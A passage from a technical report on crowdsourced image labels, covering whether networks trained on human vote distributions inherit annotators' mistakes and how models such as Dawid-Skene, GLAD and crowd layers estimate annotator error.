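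They also measure how well people agree with each other, which gives the scores a ceiling. Almost all models had lower error consistency with people than two people had with each other, but the models did share some human mistakes. A moderate distortion can make a picture suggest one particular wrong class, and in some cases both people and models chose that class. These models had not trained on human votes for the distorted pictures, so the pictures must have misled them.

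LAION-C, a collection of photographs from 16 classes with six highly artificial distortions, gives a similar baseline for recent models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory and tested 58 models on the pictures. The error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the chart caption, though the text says 0 to 0.4. Some models were much more accurate than people. The best model averaged 67.5%, and the best person 55.2%.

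The LAION-C paper concludes that better performance has not made the models more human-like. Each participant saw different pictures, so agreement between two people can't be measured for comparison. The pictures also range from very easy to nearly impossible, which probably accounts for some of the agreement between people and models. A score of 0.45 between people and a model can therefore arise without any training on vote shares, and by itself it is weak evidence of inheritance.

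### Networks trained on CIFAR-10N labels

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) did train networks on people's answers. They used thirteen methods to train on the human labels of 40,000 CIFAR-10N pictures, then tested the networks on the other 10,000. The networks were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate, while the three sets of human labels were 81.9% to 82.8% accurate. Since every network beat the annotators, none can have copied every kind of human error at its full rate.

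Liu and colleagues then found that pairs of networks often chose the same wrong class, while a network and a person did so much less often ($p = 9 \times 10^{-10}$). To check that shared training labels did not cause this, they trained networks on different workers' answers. In another test, they varied the architecture. They used a matching score on test pictures chosen so that half the answers were right and half wrong. Pairs of networks still scored 0.57 or more, while a network and a person scored 0.50 or less.

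This does not rule out that networks inherit human mistakes, because Liu and colleagues trained on one-hot human labels rather than vote distributions. All but one or two of their methods are also designed to reduce the influence of wrong labels, so they were likely to remove human errors. The most relevant result is from the plain network, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which was 85.0% accurate.

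Two annotators also often make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues compared how often each kind of pair chose the same wrong class, and found no significant difference between pairs of people and pairs made up of a person and a network ($p = 0.97$). Pairs of networks chose the same wrong class more often than either.

Error consistency leads to the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from their figures for how often at least one member of a pair is right. For two annotators, the error rates of CIFAR-10N and its majority labels give a range for error consistency rather than an exact value.

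| Pair | Both wrong | Both wrong by chance | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 4.4% to 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Plain network and one annotator | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.11 |
| Plain network and majority of three | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Plain network and Co-teaching network | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.56 |

Co-teaching, the most accurate of the thirteen methods, trains two networks that select pictures with plausible labels for each other. Its errors overlap heavily with those of the plain network, while two people's errors overlap only slightly more than expected by chance. An individual annotator's errors include many slips, which no other person or network can be expected to repeat on the same picture.

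Taking the majority label of three annotators removes many of the slips, and the network's agreement with people then rises. The plain network was wrong on 15% of all pictures, 23% of those that one annotator got wrong, and 32% of those that the majority got wrong. We would expect this if the network shared people's common mistakes but not their individual ones, but also if some pictures were hard for everyone. In a separate comparison using CIFAR-10H, Liu and colleagues found that both people and networks were less accurate on pictures that people took longer to label or disagreed about.

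Their results therefore rule out full inheritance, in which a network would reproduce all of the annotators' errors, including their slips. They don't show how many of the shared confusions the networks inherited. The strongest evidence that networks inherit any comes from Lim and colleagues, whose networks often gave an annotator's wrong answer on pictures that weren't in their training data. But neither Lim and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a comparison with networks trained on the ground-truth labels, so the pictures alone might explain the shared mistakes.

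### An experiment that would decide the question

No published study seems to have compared the wrong answers of a network trained on CIFAR-10H votes with those of an identical network trained on ground-truth labels. Peterson and colleagues report that training on the votes reduced the number of errors by 6%, but the remaining errors could still have shifted towards the ones people make.

The data for a direct test already exist. Researchers could reuse Peterson and colleagues' ten-part split, which leaves every picture out of training once. They would repeat this with several kinds of label, keeping the architecture and initial weights the same:

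| Training labels | What they would reveal |
|---|---|
| Ground-truth labels | mistakes that the pictures cause without any votes |
| Human label distributions | the total effect of the votes |
| Votes with wrong majorities corrected | whether any effect depends on the wrong majorities |
| Votes exchanged within each class | whether it depends on the votes for individual pictures |

The researchers would correct a wrong majority by swapping the shares of the winning class and the ground-truth class. The invented deer picture would then have 28 votes for deer and 20 for horse. Its target would be exactly as soft as before, and only the top class would change.

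The main result would come from left-out pictures on which most people are wrong. Let $w(x)$ be the wrong class that people favour for such a picture $x$. The effect of the votes is

$$\Delta = P\bigl(\hat y_{\text{votes}}(x) = w(x)\bigr) - P\bigl(\hat y_{\text{truth}}(x) = w(x)\bigr),$$

where $\hat y$ is the top answer of a network trained on the votes or on the ground truth. Suppose networks trained on ground-truth labels give the people's wrong answer on 20% of these pictures, and networks trained on votes give it on 30%. Then the pictures alone account for 20 points, and the votes add 10. If both figures were 30%, the networks would share many human mistakes without having inherited any of them from the votes. A negative value is possible too, because soft labels made the networks slightly more accurate overall.

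This is difficult to test because there are few such pictures. The average share of votes that match the majority label is only half a percentage point higher than the share that match the ground-truth label, and that gap comes entirely from pictures where the two labels differ. If the wrong class leads the correct one by 40 points on average in those pictures, there are about 125 of them. With one network of each kind, a rise from 20% to 30% would be less than two standard errors. Training many networks from different starting points would remove much of the random variation, but it would not add pictures.

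Some of the 125 pictures would have to be excluded because, where the dataset's label is wrong, the majority may be right, and a network that agrees with the majority has not made a mistake. Ambiguous pictures should also be counted separately from misleading ones, which requires information beyond the votes.

CIFAR-10H records which annotator gave each label, so the researchers could also train networks on the votes of half the annotators and score them against the other half. Each half would have about 25 votes per picture. The error consistency between the two halves' majority labels would show how far people's common mistakes recur from one group to another, and so how high a network could reasonably score. Misclassification agreement would show whether the wrong classes match. The researchers could also compute Caglar and colleagues' breadth and strength from the same answers, to see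 whether the direction of the networks' confusions becomes more like people's.

The missing control would be easier to add with CIFAR-10N. Researchers could repeat Lim and colleagues' procedure with ground-truth labels and count how often the networks still give the annotator's wrong answer on pictures left out of training. The Random 1 labels contain about 8,600 errors, which makes the average far more precise. Many of those errors are slips, so the roughly 240 pictures on which all three workers gave the same wrong answer would be a better test of shared confusion, once any with wrong ground-truth labels had been removed. This version tests one-hot human labels, so it could complement the CIFAR-10H experiment but not replace it.

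### What shared errors cost a team

Whether models make people's mistakes has a practical consequence when the two work together. Liu and colleagues paired each network with a person and first asked how accurate the pair could be if someone always picked the right answer whenever either had given it. Such a pair fails only when both are wrong. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the share of pictures on which both are wrong is

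$$b = e_1 e_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,(1 - p_e),$$

which follows from the definition of error consistency. The first term is what chance would produce, and the second is the cost of erring together.

The plain network and one annotator were both wrong on 4.2% of the pictures ($b$), so the best possible accuracy for the pair was 95.8%. When the plain network was paired with another network instead, the limit was only 92.3%, even though Liu and colleagues chose the most helpful partner and it was about eight points more accurate than the annotator. If the person and the plain network had an error consistency of 0.56, as the two networks do, they would both be wrong on 10.5% of the pictures, and their limit would fall to 89.5% with their individual accuracies unchanged.

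In practice nobody knows which answer is right, so Liu and colleagues kept the network's answer when its confidence was above 0.6 and otherwise took the partner's. The table shows the accuracy of this rule.

| Network | Alone | With one annotator | With majority of three | With the best other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 85.0% | 90.1% | 93.2% | 87.3% |
| PeerLoss | 86.8% | 90.6% | 93.3% | 88.0% |
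| CORES | 84.5% | 89.2% | 91.4% | 86.2% |

Adding one annotator helped more than adding the best available partner network, even though the annotator is less accurate than any of these networks. The gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers compared thresholds on the test pictures themselves. For comparison, three annotators working without a network reach 91.0% by majority vote. The plain network with one annotator comes within a percentage point of that, and uses the annotator only for pictures on which its confidence is low.

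The rule works because people are still fairly accurate where the network is unsure. Liu and colleagues fitted a line in which human accuracy rises only from about 70% to 81% as the network's confidence goes from 0 to 1.

Training on human votes could weaken this advantage. Pavlovic and colleagues want a network to have low confidence where people are unsure, which is desirable for predicting human judgments. But if the network passes its low-confidence pictures to a person, more of them would be pictures that people also find hard. If the picture shows a clearly recognisable deer that most people take for a horse, the person would probably confirm the mistake. A mistake inherited with high confidence would be worse, because the picture would never be passed to a person. Nobody seems to have tested teams that include a network trained on vote distributions, so the size of this loss is unknown.

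By the same reasoning, a network that errs like people could replace the human partner, and Liu and colleagues propose pairing one with an ordinary network. The humanlike network would probably be less accurate alone, but it would share fewer errors with its partner, so the pair might do better than two ordinary networks.

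## Estimating annotators' errors from their votes

If researchers knew how often each annotator mistakes a deer for a horse, they could correct the votes before training a network on them. Since the 1970s, statisticians have had methods for estimating these error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. The methods work well for careless mistakes and for annotators of unequal skill, but they fail when most people make the same mistake on the same pictures.

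### One split, two explanations

Suppose 60% of people call a picture a deer and 40% call it a horse. Two simple models produce this split. In the first, the picture is too blurry to tell which animal it shows. Of all pictures that look like it, 60% show deer, and people answer "deer" 60% of the time whichever animal was photographed. In the second, the picture is recognisably a deer, but each viewer has a 40% chance of mistaking it for a horse.

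| | Undecidable picture | Recognisable deer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such pictures that show a deer | 60% | 100% |
| Chance that a viewer answers deer | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of exactly 31 deer votes out of 51 | 11% | 11% |
| Best output for deer | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The chances match for every possible count, not just for 31 votes. Votes can only shift the odds between two explanations if one of them makes those votes more likely, so here the odds stay where they started. In symbols, for a picture $x$, an answer $\ell$ and a true class $k$,

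$$P(\ell \mid x) = \sum_k P(\ell \mid k, x)\,P(k \mid x).$$

We can estimate the left side from the votes. The right side combines two unknowns: people's error rates on this picture and the probability of each class given the picture. Many pairs of values for these unknowns give the same total, however many people vote. This is an identification problem, and solving it requires either new evidence or an assumption.

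### The Dawid–Skene model

The classic assumption is that annotators' error rates depend on an image's true class but not on the individual image. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

Applied to pictures, their model gives each picture one hidden true class and each annotator a confusion matrix. Once the true class is fixed, the annotators answer independently of each other. The method then alternates between guessing the classes and guessing the matrices:

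1. Take the majority label as a first guess at each picture's true class.
2. For each annotator, count how often each answer went with each guessed class, and turn the counts into a confusion matrix. Work out how common each class is as well.
3. Use the matrices to recompute the probability of each true class for each picture.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$, and $A_m(\ell \mid k)$ is the chance that annotator $m$ answers $\ell$ when the true class is $k$, then the probability that picture $n$ belongs to class $k$ is

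$$t_n(k) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_m A_m(\ell_{nm} \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j \prod_m A_m(\ell_{nm} \mid j)},$$

where $\ell_{nm}$ is the answer that annotator $m$ gave for picture $n$.

Suppose three annotators all say horse. Each of them calls a deer a horse 20% of the time and a horse a horse 90% of the time, and the two animals are equally common. Then the odds for horse are

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.2^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.008} \approx 91 \text{ to } 1.$$

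If one of the three says deer instead, and deer and horse are the only answers, the odds that the picture is a horse drop to $0.9^2 \times 0.1$ against $0.2^2 \times 0.8$, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.72. When step 2 runs again, the dissenter's answer counts as 0.72 of an error on a horse and 0.28 of a correct answer on a deer.

Votes for different classes carry different weight. For these annotators, a horse vote multiplies the odds for horse by 4.5, while a deer vote multiplies the odds for deer by 8, because they overuse the horse label. If someone votes horse equally often for both animals, their vote multiplies the odds by 1 and so has no effect, whereas a majority vote would count it in full.

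Dawid and Skene's algorithm starts from a guess and improves it until no small change to the parameters gives a better fit. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the result may not be the best fit overall, so the first guess matters. The algorithm is therefore less reliable than Dawid and Skene suggest when they call it a "slow but sure" way to reach the best-fitting parameters.

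The method often helps. The same survey reports that it cut the share of wrong labels from 34.9% under majority voting to 30.0% on a text-search dataset, from 10.3% to 7.3% on a set of sentence pairs, and from 21.3% to 12.0% on Bluebird, a two-class set of 108 items with 39 annotators. But it did worse than majority voting on LabelMe, a set of photographs of places with at most three labels each. *Peerannot* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software library for such methods, reports that a network trained on Dawid–Skene labels reached 81.1% accuracy on LabelMe, compared with 85.6% for majority labels and 86.4% for plain vote shares.

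A likely reason is the shortage of data. With ten classes, each confusion matrix has 90 free numbers, but a CIFAR-10H worker gave only 200 answers. About ten of those were wrong, which is too few to estimate 90 rates well. Lefort and colleagues note that the choice of method hardly matters on CIFAR-10H, since majority voting is already almost perfect. The methods they compared did identify the same workers as the worst.

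### What agreement can reveal

Researchers can estimate annotators' error rates without an answer key by measuring how often the annotators agree. Suppose deer and horses are equally common, and two annotators each label either animal correctly with probability $a$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. If they agree on 82% of the pictures, then $a$ is 0.9.

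It could also be 0.1, since two people who are nearly always wrong agree just as often. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues extend this calculation to many classes in *When Annotators Disagree*, and rule out the second solution by assuming that every annotator is right more than half the time. They also assume that all annotators have the same confusion matrix, that confusions are symmetric, that the class frequencies are known, and that annotators err independently given the true class. The symmetry assumption is wrong for CIFAR-10N, whose workers labeled deer as horses more often than horses as deer.

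The Dawid–Skene model drops most of these restrictions but needs a third annotator. With two classes and two annotators, there are four combinations of answers, whose shares give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: how common deer are, and two error rates for each annotator. A third annotator raises both totals to seven. Parameters are *identifiable* if the data could in principle determine them, and *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) sets out the general result, due to Joseph Kruskal. With two or more hidden classes, two annotators' answers never determine the parameters uniquely, but three annotators' answers can.

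Estimating these errors also requires annotators to respond differently to different classes, because otherwise their votes carry no information about the true class. Researchers must name the hidden classes too, because a model with deer and horse swapped throughout fits the votes equally well. They usually do this by assuming that annotators are mostly right.

The theory also requires many pictures that the same three people have labelled. If CIFAR-10H's pictures went to workers at random, two workers would share only four pictures on average, and three workers would almost never share one. The algorithm still runs, because it compares each worker with the other 50 or so people who saw the same picture. But it then measures how each worker differs from the crowd, which is a poor guide to the worker's errors when the crowd is wrong.

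### When people share a mistake

The independence assumption means that, once the true class is fixed, one annotator's error tells nothing about another's. Pictures that mislead people break it. In the earlier example of antlerless deer seen from the side, people call a quarter of all deer horses 65% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. The average is 20%, so the confusion matrix is the one from the worked example. But three people now all call a deer a horse with probability

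$$0.25 \times 0.65^3 + 0.75 \times 0.05^3 \approx 0.069,$$

not 0.008. The true odds for horse are about 11 to 1 where the model gives 91 to 1. Adding voters widens the gap. If ten people say horse, the model's odds are 3.4 million to 1, while the true odds are about 104 to 1.

These figures assume that the error rates are known. When the algorithm has to estimate them, it underestimates how often annotators mistake a deer for a horse. With 51 voters, nearly every side view of an antlerless deer has a majority for horse, so step 1 files it under horses. Only the easy deer are left in step 2, so the estimated rate of calling a deer a horse is 5% instead of 20%. If deer and horses are equally common, the "horses" now include one misfiled deer for every four real horses, which lowers the estimated rate of recognising a horse from 90% to 85%. Using these rates, step 3 classifies a side view with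 33 votes for horse and 18 for deer as a horse with near certainty, and further rounds change nothing.

In the resulting estimated confusion matrix, people hardly ever mistake deer for horses, and some wrong labels are assigned full confidence. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, these labels are reliable, since another crowd would repeat them, but not valid.

The Dawid–Skene model also handles close votes poorly. The deer picture from the start of the report had 28 votes for horse and 20 for deer. Leaving out the three dog votes and using the original error rates, the odds are $4.5^{28}$ to $8^{20}$, or 1.7 to 1 for horse. If a single voter had switched to deer, they would have been 21 to 1 for deer. Yet neither class fits the votes well. With these rates, 48 voters should cast about 10 horse votes if the picture shows a deer and about 43 if it shows a horse, and 28 is far from both. Bayes'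 rule only compares how well the two classes fit. The model doesn't allow for pictures that split people evenly, so with many voters its soft labels are nearly always close to one-hot, even for truly ambiguous pictures.

Simulations with correlated mistakes need careful reading. Lefort and colleagues simulated 30 workers who labelled 200 items in five classes, with ten labels per item. In one version, each worker had its own confusion matrix. In the other, 24 "students" each copied the matrix of one of six "teachers".

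| Method | Separate matrices | Copied matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 77.5% | 71.0% |
| Dawid–Skene | 89.0% | 75.5% |
| Dawid–Skene with ten clusters of workers | 77.0% | 81.5% |

Dawid–Skene lost most of its lead when workers shared tendencies. A variant that sorts workers into clusters did better, probably because it had only ten matrices to estimate instead of 30. But students and teachers still answered independently given an image's true class, so they shared tendencies on deer in general but not on particular deer images. The simulation is therefore an easier test than one in which workers confuse the same images. With 200 items, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

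The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues includes a harder test, with 80 simulated annotators in four groups. Members of each group share an impression of each item, which may be wrong, and report it with errors of their own. Methods that first grouped annotators by how their answers correlate were more accurate than methods that ignored the groups. This makes sense, because 20 annotators reporting a shared impression provide little more information than one independent annotator.

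Grouping annotators helps only if different groups make different errors. If a low-resolution deer looks like a horse to everybody, there is only one group, and the model can recover that group's impression but has no other group's votes to check it against.

Records of who gave each answer can sometimes help distinguish an undecidable picture from one that some annotators misread. People who are usually accurate should do no better than the rest on an undecidable picture, but they might on a recognisable deer. Suppose the more accurate half of 51 voters answers deer 80% of the time and the other half 40%. The total is still a 60–40 split, but the gap between the halves is about three times its standard error, which suggests misreading. Finding no gap would be inconclusive, since a picture can mislead good annotators too. The test is also poorly suited to CIFAR-10H because, as Lefort and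 colleagues observe, its workers disagree so little that there is hardly any data to distinguish the best from the merely good.

### Adding the difficulty of the picture

An obvious repair is to let error rates vary between pictures. GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", does this with one number per annotator and one per picture. If $\alpha_j$ is the ability of annotator $j$ and $\beta_i > 0$ is the easiness of picture $i$, the chance of a correct answer is

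$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i}} .$$

In GLAD, an annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time when the image's easiness is 1, and 55% of the time when it is 0.1. GLAD spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes.

In GLAD's formula, the accuracy of any annotator with positive ability falls towards 50% as a picture gets harder, but never below it. GLAD therefore can't represent a picture that most competent annotators get wrong. It also can't represent errors that favour one wrong class. With ten classes, an annotator with positive ability would label a deer as a horse at most about 6% of the time, so GLAD would attribute 28 horse votes out of 51 to a difficult picture of a horse.

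GLAD's formula uses only the product of an annotator's ability and an image's easiness, so doubling every ability and halving every easiness leaves the result unchanged. Something other than the votes, such as a prior assumption about typical abilities, has to fix the scale. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues lists GLAD among the methods without an identifiability guarantee.

In the simulations with separate and copied matrices, GLAD scored 77.5% and 64.5% respectively, no better than majority voting in one and worse in the other. When Lefort and colleagues used GLAD to find the hardest CIFAR-10H pictures, the results were much the same as those from using the entropy of the votes. This is to be expected, because GLAD uses the same votes and rates a picture as hard when people disagree about it, whatever the reason.

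A more flexible model gives each picture its own confusion matrix and adds it to the annotator's, so it can describe a deer that looks like a horse. A method built on this model had the lowest error of all on Bluebird (8.3%), but did slightly worse than Dawid–Skene on the two text datasets. If each picture can have any pattern of confusion, a misleading deer and an ordinary horse can both explain a majority for horse, and the choice between them depends on the method's assumptions about typical patterns.

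### Learning confusions inside the network

All these methods work from the votes alone and never look at the pictures. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, put the annotators into the network instead. The network outputs a distribution $f(x)$ over the true classes, and an extra "crowd layer" multiplies it by each annotator's confusion matrix to predict what that annotator will answer:

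$$q^{(m)}(x) = A_m f(x).$$

Training compares each prediction with the annotator's actual vote and adjusts the network and the matrices together. The matrices can account for annotators' mistakes, so $f$ doesn't have to reproduce them. Afterwards, developers remove the crowd layer and keep $f$. Fixing every matrix to represent an annotator who never errs would make this ordinary training on the human label distribution.

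Whether the mistakes do go there is another identification problem. Suppose people call 20% of deer horses and always recognise a horse. All three of these solutions predict the votes perfectly:

| Network's output for a deer | Annotators' rate of calling a deer a horse | Predicted horse votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 deer | 20% | 20% |
| 0.90 deer, 0.10 horse | 11% | 20% |
| 0.80 deer, 0.20 horse | 0% | 20% |

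The network reproduces none of the human confusion in the top row and all of it in the bottom row, but the training loss does not distinguish the two cases.

In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) choose among the solutions that fit the votes by adding a penalty on the diagonal entries of the matrices, which are the annotators' rates of correct answers. The penalty is lowest for the solution in which annotators are least reliable. In the table, the diagonal entries for deer and horse add up to 1.80, 1.89 and 2.00 from top to bottom, so the method selects the top row.

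They prove that this recovers the true matrices if the model fits the votes exactly and if, averaged over annotators, each label goes to its own class more often than to any other. The argument is short. Let $P$ be the confusion matrix of the network's own answers, so that $\hat{A}P = A$, where $\hat{A}$ is the estimated annotator matrix and $A$ the true one. Then

$$a_{ii} = \sum_j \hat{a}_{ij}\,p_{ji} \le \hat{a}_{ii}\sum_j p_{ji} = \hat{a}_{ii},$$

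because $\hat{a}_{ii}$ is the largest entry in its row. The estimated accuracies can never be lower than the true ones, and pushing them down as far as they will go makes the two equal, which leaves the network with no errors.

Tanno and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with four simulated annotators who were right only 45% of the time on average. One mixed up similar classes such as cats and dogs, and another attached the wrong names to classes. The table gives test accuracy.

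| Method | Four labels per picture | One label per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the annotators | 52.3% | 36.0% |
| Best earlier method based on EM | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| Annotator matrices, no penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| Annotator matrices with penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |

Modelling the annotators improved accuracy greatly, even with one label per picture, because the network can combine different people's labels for similar pictures. The penalty added only about a point of accuracy, although it roughly halved the error in the estimated matrices when there were four labels per picture. Training seems to reach sensible solutions without much help. On MNIST digits, accuracy fell steeply once the annotators were too unreliable to meet the condition in the proof.

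The simulated annotators' mistakes depended only on the class, exactly as the model assumes. The method also did better in a test without this built-in advantage, on real heart ultrasound images labelled by people ranging from novices to trained sonographers. But that test had reference labels only for images on which the three most experienced sonographers agreed, which excludes many of the images that might be ambiguous.

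For a confusion that strikes particular pictures, the crowd layer can make matters worse. Return to the antlerless side views. Ordinary deer get 5% horse votes and real horses get 90%. A single matrix has to serve for all deer, so the penalty settles on those two rates. To predict the 65% of horse votes on a side view, the network's output $h$ for horse must satisfy

$$0.05\,(1-h) + 0.90\,h = 0.65,$$

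which gives $h \approx 0.71$. The correction has raised the wrong class from 0.65 to 0.71. For a picture with 40% horse votes the answer is 0.41, whether it is undecidable or a deer that people misread. Tanno and colleagues name both underlying assumptions, one true class per image and errors that don't depend on the image, as limits of their method, and say that most disagreement arises on difficult cases.

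Other ways of choosing a single solution have similar limits. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) prove in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* that a crowd layer can recover the right classifier from a finite dataset in which each annotator labels only some items. Among other conditions, each class must have pictures that certainly belong to it and an annotator who almost never gets it wrong. An extra term in the loss removes the need for such experts. CoNAL, a variant of the crowd layer, adds one confusion matrix that all annotators share. It did slightly better than the plain version on LabelMe (88.9% against 87.2%), but the shared confusions in that dataset come largely from overlapping classes, such as tall buildings that stand inside a city.

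Letting the matrices depend on the picture would fit the side views, but it also brings back the original problem of two unknown functions of the same picture multiplied together. COINNet, a method described in the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, avoids this by assuming that most pictures follow each annotator's usual matrix and only a few are exceptions. On CIFAR-10N it reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the crowd layer. That is close to the 92.9% that Wei and colleagues got from ground-truth labels, though the networks may not be comparable. The assumption that exceptions are rare therefore seems to suit CIFAR-10N well, but it is less suitable when a recognisable type of misleading picture is common.

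### One truth or several

Every model so far has a single true class per picture. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* makes that assumption optional. It keeps the three sources of error described earlier (the item, the annotator and passing states such as fatigue) but lets the truth take either of two forms:

$$\mu_j \ \text{ (one truth for item } j\text{)}, \qquad \mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij} \ \text{ (a truth for each annotator } i\text{)}.$$

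Here $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how annotator $i$ reads the item. Two people who set different thresholds for calling a remark offensive would differ in $\delta$ without either making an error.

The paper applies both versions to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other and wrote down their reasons. Two months later they judged the pooled answers and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An error can mean either an answer that differs from the consensus or one that the annotator who gave it later rejects. The table compares the standard deviations given earlier, which use the first definition, with those for the second.

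| Source of variation | Departs from the consensus | Rejected by its own author |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Annotator | 0.30 | 1.19 |

The labels are the same in both columns. Only the definition of an error has changed, and with it the apparent source of the trouble. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, but only about two thirds of the odds that the author would later reject the answer. People stood by their readings of unclear sentences. (The ninefold figure is partly built in, because the paper identifies ambiguous items from the annotations themselves.)

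The paper bases the choice between versions on who accepts whose answers in a dataset. One shared truth is a reasonable model if acceptance depends mostly on the item, but individual truths fit better if it depends on the people and on particular pairs of people. In the sentence data, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items and 0.48 between pairs, and the paper concludes that the task is closer to individual truths.

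That claim seems too strong, because items mattered nearly as much as judges, there were only four judges, and a strict judge doesn't necessarily have a different view of what is true. The paper also warns that two people may accept each other's answers because they share a rule of thumb or had the same training.

Under the framework, photographs of animals should have a single truth for all viewers. A viewer who calls the deer a horse today and again in two months is consistent, so measuring against that viewer's own truth would show no error, even though both answers are wrong. Even with a single truth, the framework doesn't separate undecidable pictures from misleading ones, because its item term covers both.

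### Noise to remove or information to keep

Plank divides the methods for handling disagreement into those that resolve it and those that embrace it. Dawid–Skene and the agreement method of Bucarelli and colleagues resolve it by treating a split vote as a noisy version of one correct label and trying to recover that label.

There is a good case for estimating annotators' errors when the question has a factual answer, such as whether the main object in a CIFAR-10 picture is a deer. If annotators err independently and their error rates are known, the chance of a wrong final label falls exponentially with the number of annotators. Treating careless mistakes as legitimate disagreement would lose that gain.

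Plank argues the other side, mainly with evidence from language tasks. Aggregating votes leaves each item with only one answer, even where several are plausible, and one study of sentence pairs found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Dropping the disputed items wastes data, and models trained only on items with high agreement can perform worse. Plank still accepts a single truth for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, and she says that telling errors from signal is an important and neglected problem.

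Hechinger and colleagues take the idea further by dropping the true class altogether, and apply their model to CIFAR-10H. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per class, and its position determines which vote shares are likely and how far they may vary. The positions also show which classes tend to attract votes together. This describes how people respond to pictures more faithfully than a Dawid–Skene label, which would turn nearly every split among 51 voters into near certainty. But without a true class, no vote can count as a mistake, so a picture of a deer that 40% of people misread gets the same position as an undecidable picture with the same votes.

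The two camps are partly answering different questions: which animal was in front of the camera, and how clearly a 32×32 picture shows it. The first has one answer, but the second can be a matter of degree. A classifier that outputs probabilities needs an answer to the second question.

A developer who can't tell undecidable pictures from misread ones can still do better than by removing all the disagreement or keeping all of it. Suppose a fraction $u$ of the pictures with a 60–40 vote are undecidable, with deer on 60% of them, and the rest are recognisable deer. The best output for deer is then

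$$0.6\,u + 1\,(1-u) = 1 - 0.4\,u .$$

If half are undecidable, the result is 0.80, midway between the vote share and certainty. Finding $u$ requires information beyond the votes, which could come from asking the same people again, consulting experts or showing sharper versions of the pictures.

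## Collecting evidence that tells ambiguity from error

Collecting more votes cannot show whether a disputed picture is ambiguous or people misread it. A reliable record that the animal was a deer isn't enough either, because the record may rest on information that isn't in the picture.

Most datasets contain no evidence that would separate ambiguity from error. Schmarje and colleagues use "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms because they often do not separate the causes of disagreement. Researchers could collect several kinds of evidence, each of which reveals only some of these causes.

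| Evidence | Slips | Shared confusion | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person asked again | detects | misses | detects if people guess afresh |
| Reasons judged later by their author | detects | mostly misses | partly detects |
| Reasons judged by other people | detects | detects if a judge knows better | partly detects |
| "Unsure" option | misses | misses | detects if people notice it |
| Response time | detects some very fast ones | misses | cannot tell it from other difficulty |
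| Experts | detects | detects if experts don't share it | suggests it if experts also split |
| Longer look at the same picture | detects | detects some | suggests it if the split remains |
| Sharper picture | shows who was wrong | shows who was wrong | misses on its own |

### Asking the same person again

People rarely make the same slip twice when they label a picture again. If someone misclicks on 5% of pictures and the misclicks fall evenly on nine wrong classes, the chance of repeating a particular misclick is about 0.6%. Someone who misreads a deer's shape and answers horse will probably answer horse again, while someone who guesses between deer and horse will switch about half the time.

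When someone labels the same picture twice, a changed answer suggests a slip or a guess. A repeated answer is harder to interpret, because people may remember their first answer or always choose a default label, such as "horse", when they can't decide. That habit would make an ambiguous picture look like one they had misread.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study of labelling errors in image test sets, Guo (2026) repeated 12 questions to an annotator, who gave the same answer to each as before. When correcting the results, Guo still assumes that this annotator missed 29% of the wrong labels. Twelve repeats are also too few to establish consistency, since a person who changes one answer in five would still repeat all twelve about 7% of the time.

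Showing annotators a rival answer can provide more evidence. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test from an earlier project, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). Trained annotators looked again at difficult images where the AI model GPT-4o's answer had differed from theirs. In about half the cases, they admitted a mistake or added the model's answer to their own. Seeing the rival answer may also have led some of them to accept a wrong label.

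### Reasons that annotators can check

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) combined re-asking with written reasons. They worked with text, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* used their data to compare its two definitions of error. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs from a collection known for disagreement. The possible labels were that the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or does neither.

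1. Each annotator chooses one or more labels for a pair and writes a one-sentence explanation for each.
2. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations without names, including their own, and judge whether each one makes sense for its label.
3. A label counts as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepts their own explanation.
4. All other labels count as valid, even if a pair has several.

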